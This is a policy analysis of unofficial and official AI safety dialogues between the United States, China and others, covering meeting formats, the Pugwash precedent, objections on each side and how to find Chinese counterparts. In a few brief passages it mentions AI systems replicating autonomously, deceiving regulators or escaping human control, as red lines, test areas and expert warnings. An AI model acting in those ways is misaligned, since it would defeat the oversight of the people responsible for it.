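# Building AI dialogue between the United States, China and other research communities: methods and obstacles

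## Who talks to whom, and in what kinds of meeting

In international dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI), people from different countries meet to discuss the dangers of the technology and what to do about them. Governments hold a few of these meetings, and think tanks, universities and non-profit groups hold the rest. American and Chinese participants have discussed AI at such unofficial meetings since about 2018. Much of the demand for more contact comes from people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

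Contact between the United States and China gets most of the attention because the two countries lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, credit the two together with most of the global progress in the field. It is less clear how close China is to the United States. In the opinion article *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) rated the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but he also described Chinese companies as short of computing power and anxious to narrow a gap. Either way, a precaution that only American companies take does not cover some very capable models.

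The two governments also share some fears. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said both worry that terrorists or other non-state groups will use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues add a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while otherwise remaining rivals. The parallel is loose. When discussing proposals for a nuclear-style inspectorate, Edelman pointed out that private companies invented modern AI with help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it.

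Ties with the rest of the world are thin for a more ordinary reason: jobs in AI safety are scarce there. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a person in San Francisco, Washington or London can make a well-paid career of worrying about AI, while in China the same concern is "more of a hobby". This is one writer's judgement after living in Beijing, not based on a headcount, and it concerns only China. But a shortage of jobs should limit contact in Nairobi or São Paulo too, because professional contact mostly grows out of shared employers, conferences and funders. Where few institutions pay for the work, few people will have time to correspond with a visiting American.

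After two days at a United Nations conference in Geneva in mid-2026, Edelman described countries with few resources that see themselves as receiving the rules of AI and want to help write them. Some Chinese scholars also urge Washington and Beijing to give such countries a part. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that global AI governance must include developing countries and cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers, as reported in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

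### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. The American and Chinese governments held one such meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, until their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start again. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by September the two sides had agreed on what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary expects the presidents to advance it in Shenzhen in November.

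Track 2 means unofficial talks between people who speak only for themselves, often former officials, scholars or scientists. Participants can take up matters that governments "may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public", according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

Track 1.5 lies between the two. The talks are unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a private capacity. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from an American think tank, treats the two unofficial formats as similar enough that most advice about one applies to the other. The two sides may send different kinds of participants. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes the third round of a series that began in 2023. The round took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, and AI was one of several subjects. The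 Chinese participants came from government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, while the only American body that MLex names is the Asia Society, a private organisation.

Edelman gave two reasons why a government would tolerate, or even welcome, private citizens discussing its security policy with a rival. First, officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each issue, so they rely on outsiders to do that work. Second, if the outsiders come back with an idea that looks foolish or politically damaging, the government can deny any connection with it. The drawback of this separation is that the participants cannot commit anyone to anything.

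Information passes between the official and unofficial tracks, and participants want it to. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting between American former officials and Chinese experts in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. The Americans met Pentagon staff before they left and had another meeting scheduled for their return. One of them, a former senior official who spoke anonymously, assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the delegation, but did not mind, reasoning that a report through Chinese intelligence would get the American message to Beijing faster.

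### Statements, policy talks and research

A meeting's track determines who may attend, but the choice of participants should also depend on its purpose. Unofficial contact on AI has served three purposes that call for different people.

Some scientists meet to agree on a text and publish it. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, leading Chinese and Western computer scientists have signed joint statements. One sets out "red lines", things that AI must never do, such as replicating autonomously or deceiving regulators. The statements' influence comes from the signatories' reputations, and they do not bind any company or government.

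Policy and security talks have longer-term aims, which are to help each side understand how the other thinks and to draft rules that governments might later adopt. They suit former officials, retired officers and foreign policy specialists. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such series since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). In the group that met in Thailand, the American members found that the Chinese side preferred to begin from broad principles, so they brought scenarios. In one, set between the invented countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, an algorithm's error causes one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot. The players soon realized that in a tense moment neither country would believe the other's explanation unless the country giving it had already done extensive work on safety standards and on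 showing how its systems behave.

The group then moved on to definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and, by 2024, draft standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. This encouraging account comes from two American participants who had an interest in the talks' success, and DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese member of the group.

Talks of this type can also produce a published text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The discussion was off the record, but the two delegations of former officials and experts issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

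Joint technical research needs people who can build and test AI systems, and it produces a paper, a test or a set of results. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China and organises contact with people abroad, gives an example in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). An international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied the risks of letting AI agents based on language models do scientific work, and proposed ways to reduce them.

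Researchers also cooperate on technical work without running experiments together. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group wrote most of one, and contributors and reviewers for the two included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu and Tencent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of existing research, lists a writer from Concordia AI alongside others from Berkeley, Oxford and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation. In work like this, engineers and researchers from both countries read the same evidence and argue over the same wording. Nobody has to share a model, code or unpublished data, which may be why this work has been easier to arrange.

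The pool of possible research partners in China is growing. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Monthly output rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Concordia figure cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). However, Chinese publications could increase without any new joint projects.

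### How many dialogues exist

The most careful public count, now old, is Concordia AI's from May 2024. It listed 8 Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only 2 dealt mainly with frontier AI safety and governance. Concordia AI put the number of dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone at 40 or more. Some of the 8 may have involved Europeans and no Americans, so AI made up at most about a fifth of the US-China total, and frontier safety at most a twentieth.

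In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote that Concordia AI counts 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. His article does not support reporting this as 50% growth over the 2024 count of 8, because he gives no starting date for the 12, does not say how many focus on frontier safety, and leaves unclear whether the number includes Track 1.5 meetings, as the 2024 figure did. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the full report in July 2026, but the 12 should not be attributed to that edition without checking its scope. For now, "about a dozen" is a fair description of the number of dialogues, but the figures do not establish a trend.

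Concordia AI counts series rather than individual meetings, so the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had met twice by May 2024, appear as one dialogue. A series that lapsed after its first session can therefore count as much as one that has met for years. The count also depends on what qualifies as a dialogue "focused on AI". The Track 1.5 meeting of August 2026 had AI on its agenda alongside trade and political trust, and a strict counter would leave it out.

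Concordia AI found that participants in these dialogues were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, people from industry, or specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) made the same point a few weeks later, but it cites a Concordia AI survey, so it is hardly independent evidence. Xu and Sun want more scientists included because scientists know where AI systems fail and tend to keep discussion on technical problems rather than disputes between the two governments. They also note that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. If they are right, the dialogues in 2024 needed the people who build AI to attend more than they needed additional meetings.

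### What a convener runs into

Anyone who tries to add to the list meets a series of obstacles, usually in this order:

1. Purpose. The two sides may want different things from a meeting, or only want to be seen holding one. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about social and political disruption than about AI escaping human control, and Kimmel notes that either government may have reasons to talk and do nothing.
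2. Counterparts. A counterpart is a person or institution with a comparable role and the freedom to take part, and China has few salaried posts in independent AI safety work.
3. Law. Export controls can reach a conversation as well as a shipment. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that the Biden administration had to create exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese entities on technical standards.
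4. Subject. A frank exchange about dangerous AI can teach the listener how to build it. IAPS lists this spread of knowledge among the main possible harms of Track 2 talks.
5. Meeting. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the official session of May 2024 "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve.
6. Continuity. Events that have nothing to do with AI can end contact overnight. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States.
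7. Influence. An idea from an unofficial meeting still has to convince officials who have seen many such ideas fail. When Kimmel asked 7 former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible subjects for official AI talks, they gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress. The 6 people he asked from unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful about nearly all of them.

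## Deciding whether a dialogue is worth holding

A meeting of experts reduces risk only if someone with authority over AI later acts differently because of it. Supporters of unofficial dialogue describe a series of steps that could lead to this, any of which can fail.

### From conversation to policy

Participants first have to understand each other. Santoro (2022) reports that when American and Chinese nuclear experts compared their definitions of "strategic stability", the Americans mostly meant preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese definition covered all of foreign policy. Until they knew this, they could agree or disagree about stability while meaning different things by it.

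If the same people keep meeting, they form a network, and each member advises a government or employer at home. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect much of the benefit of dialogues to come through these networks. A Chinese scientist who leaves a meeting more worried about losing control of AI can press for better testing in China, even if the US and Chinese governments never sign an agreement. The guide cites earlier research that credits such networks with helping nuclear arms control.

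The network can also try out policies that, as Edelman argued, officials have no time to develop and can disown if they fail. On the Brookings podcast, he compared Track 2 to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity that he had worked in for years. The experts looked for common ground, and governments could then adopt some of it or none. He said outsiders may bring better ideas than officials, but did not claim that they have better access.

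Finally, if governments decide to negotiate, they can draw on people who know each other and on proposals that both sides have already criticised. None of this requires the governments to trust each other. Edelman says the Brookings-Tsinghua series has lasted because both countries have an interest in avoiding an unintended conflict. Guest and colleagues do want the individual participants to trust each other, because trust makes discussion franker and later cooperation easier.

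The early steps of a dialogue can be useful even if no agreement follows. But an expert who learns a great deal may have nobody at home to tell. Guest and colleagues also warn that participants who hear a lot about powerful AI may come away more eager to build it or to win a race for it.

### What Pugwash achieved

Advocates of AI dialogue often cite the Pugwash conferences as proof that the method works. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The organisers invited them as individuals, not delegates. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that attendance had grown to 175 by 1962. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic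 Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar effort.

Some of this credit comes from insiders. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment, found in the papers of the scientist M. Millionshchikov, that lists six treaties as results of Pugwash proposals. The assessment was a draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of the movement's work, so it was probably generous. Officials gave credit too. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties directly credited the conferences. Mikhail Gorbachev said that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons, although he said it to Joseph Rotblat, who had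 run Pugwash for years.

The best-documented case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, mainly because of Evangelista's earlier book *Unarmed Forces*, which Kraft and colleagues call the seminal work on Pugwash. American scientists had concluded that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to counter a defence is to build more warheads. They also thought defences would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. They argued this to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it, and changed some minds. Several of those colleagues had access to the Soviet leadership, which later agreed to limit missile defences.

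The evidence is weakest at the last step, because little is known about what Soviet scientists told their leaders. The leaders also had other reasons to sign: they wanted an arms control success and may already have doubted that missile defence would work. The American scientists brought the argument for the policy with them, so the case is better evidence that dialogue can persuade people than that it produces new ideas.

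The test ban of 1963 also has other explanations. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the test ban and a crisis hotline followed nine months later. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His account of the test ban begins with the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and drew worldwide attention. Pugwash could still have played a role, but these explanations suggest that scientists had most influence when something else had already made leaders want an agreement.

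Historians are more careful than advocates about how much influence they credit to Pugwash. Kraft and colleagues conclude that it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly. Evidence is limited because many of the relevant files are still classified and informal conversations leave few records.

Critics also questioned the movement's independence. Some described its Western members as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, and one scholar doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was consistently non-governmental, because the communist countries sent official delegations. Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate who paid for three of the first five conferences, was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave American anticommunists a reason to attack the group. According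 to Guest and colleagues, President Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear of similar attacks. The scientists broke with Eaton and were then almost always short of money.

The American branch of Pugwash estimated its budget for 1963 at $50,000, a little over $400,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years managed on about half that. At so low a cost, a funder might reasonably accept a low chance of success. But people study Pugwash because it seems to have worked, so it is evidence of what a dialogue can achieve at best and little guide to what the average one achieves.

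### How far the comparison holds

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a head of government had persuaded the person who could limit them. Private companies build much of frontier AI, so participants in an AI dialogue may have to persuade those companies as well as governments. The line between government and private developers is less clear in China. Guest and colleagues cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer in 2023 with funding from the central and city governments, and see no American equivalent.

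Soviet participants were closer to their government than Americans were to theirs. In Evangelista's account this helped, because respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. But these close ties also meant that Western participants could not always tell a colleague's opinion from an official line. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer government ties than American participants, which may limit what they can say. It is less clear whether their advice would reach Chinese leaders. Evangelista asks, without answering, whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet scientists had, and whether Chinese leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it.

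He notes other differences. Unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, so each meeting mattered more than a meeting between Americans and Chinese does now. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, which made spending less on weapons attractive, while China's economy has been growing relative to America's. The United States and the Soviet Union had also reached rough nuclear parity, which Evangelista counts among the conditions for their cooperation.

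Unofficial nuclear talks between Americans and Chinese are a closer match, and their results are modest. The two countries have held nuclear dialogues at various levels since the late 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) says the exchanges proved valuable during the test ban negotiations of 1994–1996 and at the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Santoro writes that experts in the unofficial talks took several years to reach a substantive discussion, but that Chinese officers who worked on nuclear weapons eventually joined. NTI (2026) describes a meeting on safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use where discussion also went deeper after a year of work. Its participants wanted to raise the talks to Track 1.5.

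Official dialogue made less progress. The American and Chinese militaries held their first nuclear dialogue in 2008, but it lapsed because China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to China-US Focus. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reported that the two countries still had no arms control agreement and that China, which had about 600 warheads, was expected to have 1,000 by 2030. An AI dialogue with similar results would help experts understand each other better and might help at a few multilateral meetings, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

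### American objections

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, has made the most developed case against expecting much from Beijing. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States, which he estimated was eight months ahead in the spring of 2026. In his view, Beijing values safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. His evidence includes the official talks of 2024, where he says Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls.

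He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions. In his judgement, China has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make, and its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. They would treat a limit on AI as arms control, and nobody could verify their compliance.

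McGuire therefore wants a dialogue confined to safety, together with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He estimates that closing loopholes in those controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because Chinese firms depend heavily on American computing power. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep a bargain because superior American systems could detect cheating. He rejects the alternatives of letting China catch up and hoping for goodwill, or waiting for a disaster.

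*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) replies that he treats the talks as a negotiation, when they should be a regular exchange of methods for testing AI and reducing its risks. Neither side would adopt a precaution in return for a concession. The idea comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), which calls it "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured that rule for its own reasons, so only the timing and setting of the announcement needed negotiating.

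That is a good answer for an exchange of testing methods, which a country can use whatever its rival does. McGuire's problem of verification remains for measures such as a pause in training, which would put a country at a disadvantage if it acted alone. He considers the nuclear statement unique because he knows of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

McGuire's remedy is also uncertain. Kimmel observes that China, which is behind in nuclear weapons, appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. If it does the same in AI, a wider gap would make an agreement less likely. But the Americans and Soviets signed their first agreements in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead, so the historical cases do not settle the matter. In any event, McGuire grants that a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later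 negotiations, which is most of what Track 2 organisers promise.

An opinion article in Townhall (2026) makes a simpler version of the leverage argument: earlier talks produced nothing because the United States lacked the leverage it now has. "Nothing" is too strong, because the newsletter AI Safety in China says the 2024 talks led to a later agreement, although the order of events alone cannot prove that they caused it.

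Other sceptics say that China talks to gain time or prestige. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, which Kimmel thinks China almost certainly wants in some fields. A government in talks, American or Chinese, can also present itself as a responsible power while it delays binding rules. The objection about delay is strongest when a government postpones something for the talks. An unofficial meeting rarely gives a government reason to do so, and the organisers can say from the start that no export control or safety rule should wait for their results. It is harder to stop participants who want prestige from gaining it, but a meeting without publicity offers little.

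Broken commitments are a more serious objection. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge it. Critics also cite slow and inadequate enforcement of trade commitments. Even a simple arrangement can go unused. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried the military hotline, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

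Kimmel concedes these points but thinks both countries still gain from cooperating on some subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons. He would start with exchanges of information that require little from either side and do more only if they go well. The 2015 agreement also shows why experts in an unofficial dialogue could usefully look for commitments that outsiders can check. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety test, but they can seldom prove what a government intended.

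### The Chinese suspicion of containment

Many Chinese objections reflect a suspicion that Washington uses AI safety to hold China back. Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), a June 2026 commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, opened by welcoming cooperation but attached conditions.

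The suspicion has some basis. McGuire openly proposes to combine safety talks with measures to slow Chinese AI. MacCarthy and Schonander list other grounds for the suspicion but do not endorse it. The international network of government AI safety institutes, set up in November 2024, left China out. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model could find unknown weaknesses in software, and it organised a project to help institutions protect themselves, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Each decision may have had a sound security reason, but together they could look to a Chinese participant like a pattern of exclusion.

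Some safety proposals would also disadvantage China more than the United States. Plan A, which Kimmel discusses, would have countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. A pause would preserve whatever lead the Americans had when it began. Pressure on Chinese companies to stop releasing open models, which anybody can download and modify, would have a similar effect, since nearly all of China's models are open.

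MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, policy on open models and access to American models off the agenda. They point out that the United States encourages its own developers to release open models, so it could hardly demand that China stop. Both governments could still discuss how to make open models safer. Kimmel also wants to leave export disputes to the economic talks that already deal with them.

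A narrower agenda helps the meeting but does not change government policy. Chinese participants may reasonably accept a testing method from Americans and still believe that Washington wants to contain China. An organiser is unlikely to change their minds, and will do better to propose precautions that American companies would also have to take, or that China would want anyway.

### What to settle before spending money

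Several of the objections depend on how a particular meeting is designed, so an organiser can check a plan against them before paying for the meeting.

- Whose decision could this change? The Soviet scientists at Pugwash could reach leaders who were about to negotiate. An organiser should be able to name the official, company or standards body that would use the results, and the participant who would take them there.
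- Would each side want the result if the other did nothing? If so, low trust between the governments matters less. If the idea works only when both comply, somebody must also explain how each could check on the other.
- Does the meeting add anything to the existing series? Sending one of them an engineer or a biosecurity specialist may cost less and achieve more.
- Who is paying, and how would that look in Washington and in Beijing? Guest and colleagues advise using funders with no strong link to a party or to a hawkish or dovish position. They also suggest inviting people from other countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two.
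- Is there money for several rounds? After seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua series, Ryan Hass described progress as "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. A budget for one conference will probably run out before the useful part.
- What could the meeting make worse? It could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, or damage a participant's career. Officials might also take it for an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy and become less willing to listen.

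An organiser should not go ahead if the main purpose is a photograph or a joint statement that nobody intends to use, if one side will attend only in return for chips or access to a model, or if the useful part of the discussion would require technical details that the participants cannot safely share. If the people available have no route to anyone who makes decisions, the meeting may still be worthwhile as a scientific exchange, but the organiser should describe it that way to funders and budget accordingly. If the only thing missing is a counterpart who is free to speak, it is better to keep looking than to hold the meeting with whoever is available.

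## Finding Chinese counterparts and a shared vocabulary

The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government offices that test frontier models. China has no single body that does this job. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, he saw laboratories, policy institutes, standards bodies and companies that each do part of the work. He suggests that foreigners, who had spent two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, may have been asking the wrong question.

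After deciding what a meeting is for, an organiser has to choose which of these bodies to approach. People who can test a model for dangerous abilities rarely work in the same place as people who can explain the results to a minister, and neither group can usually make commitments on behalf of the companies that build the models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The obvious first contact is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Eight institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two government-affiliated think tanks, launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), written days before the summit, took the association to be the Chinese government's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. It is more loosely organised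 than most of those institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it is a coalition of existing centres, as in Canada and France, and its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where many of its leading staff also have posts.

The association has official backing, but it is unclear how much authority this gives it. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. A year later the association described its role as "representing China". Neither statement shows that it can commit a ministry to anything or make a company hand over a model for testing. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer,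 Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered its launch pivotal but also pointed to substantial domestic challenges.

It can certainly bring people together. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed evening session on testing and standards, described in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). More than 70 people came, including American, British and Indian visitors and science officials from foreign embassies. A newcomer could meet many people in the field there in one evening, though few will say anything risky in front of a group that large with diplomats present.

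### Scientists and policy centres

The best-known Chinese participants in safety dialogues are senior computer scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, runs two institutes at Tsinghua. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, later founded an institute for AI industry research there. Tsinghua is a state university, but scientists of this rank can sign a statement in their own names and decide what their research groups study. At the session in July 2026, Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as dangers.

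Such people can also get access to senior officials. In July 2025 Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and two former American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. The official account omits which risks they discussed, so the meeting is not evidence that they influenced him.

The scientist with the most useful access may be someone foreigners don't already know. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he said at WAIC that AI that controls its own training could exceed human control. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, and an organiser who invited only regular dialogue participants would have missed him.

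Policy centres suit discussions of rules and crises. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of talks with Brookings by June 2026, when it published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The essays show what its staff will say in public. Sun Chenghao writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests that unofficial talks consider which other strategic weapons should always stay under human control. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, proposes better communication about serious AI incidents. She criticises Washington for treating China only as a rival, but does not criticise Chinese policy. She may have criticisms that she does not publish, and she may not be free to voice them at a meeting either.

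Two other institutes do more technical work. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, under Xue Lan, develops testing standards and scales for rating how well an organisation manages safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic and existential risks and has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is mainly interested in helping developing countries build AI expertise. Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025) reports that the Shanghai government supported the center's creation and that the university's president leads it. In July 2026 the center helped set up a UN-supported network to build this expertise, and representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework, according to Fudan University. The center would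 be a good partner for a meeting on how poorer countries can take part in AI governance, but an odd choice for a project on testing models for hacking skills.

### Laboratories, standards bodies and companies

Triolo rates the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable tester of frontier models in China. It trains its own large models, so its engineers know first-hand how such systems work, and it runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. The lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. An accompanying technical report checked 18 leading models for warning signs in areas such as biological risk, deception and self-replication.

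But the laboratory also has government support, does commercial business and competes with the developers whose models it would assess. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists among his vice-chairs people from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on mutual recognition of test results between countries. A project with his laboratory could therefore reach the people who write Chinese standards. It would also have an indirect link to the police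 through the working group, which some American institutions will find hard to accept.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is the usual link to companies. It collects voluntary safety commitments from them together with an industry alliance. The alliance is hardly independent of government. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces it to a group of institutions that the economic planning agency led in 2017. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed the commitments. Their disclosures list 43 common practices but give little detail about any one company. The most useful part for an organiser may be a clause added that year, in which the signatories promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, because an employee can show it to a manager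 who asks why the company should accept an invitation.

Companies decide how to test and release their models, within government rules. Alvin Graylin, who also attended WAIC in 2026, reports that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and rarely as a research priority. But Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, signed the 2025 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Concordia AI has reported on a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance. Graylin also describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, while firms with plans abroad often resist.

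### Concordia AI as a go-between

Beijing-based Concordia AI does several jobs that different organisations would do elsewhere. It writes a newsletter and reports, tests models, tracks the results on a public risk monitoring platform and hosts a safety forum at WAIC. In 2025 it co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, explains Chinese developments to foreign audiences, for example in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

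It can advise on whom to approach and make an introduction that the other side will take seriously. It cannot speak for the government or any company, though its work depends on good relations with both.

Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which sometimes reports on events and documents that it helped to produce, such as the risk framework. Nothing suggests that its reporting is inaccurate, and it often points out weaknesses, such as companies' thin disclosures. But an organiser who uses Concordia AI's account of the field, list of names and introductions is still relying on a single source.

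### How foreigners misjudge a counterpart

The same few people appear in most of these settings. Xue Lan leads a Tsinghua institute, signed the 2025 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, spoke at the association's events in 2025 and 2026, and took part in Concordia AI's forum. Someone who meets him in each setting may mistake his view for one shared by four organisations. Few people can discuss both AI and policy in English, so contact depends heavily on those who can. If one of them changes jobs or cannot get approval to travel, contact through several channels may stop at once.

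Visitors to China can form different but accurate impressions of Chinese views on AI safety, depending on whom they talk to. Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference. Graylin, who spoke to company staff and contacts close to the regulators, found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Triolo, writing about the safety panels and closed meetings, saw a major change since the year before and considered President Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank took a middle position, accepting that loss of control is a risk but ranking it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

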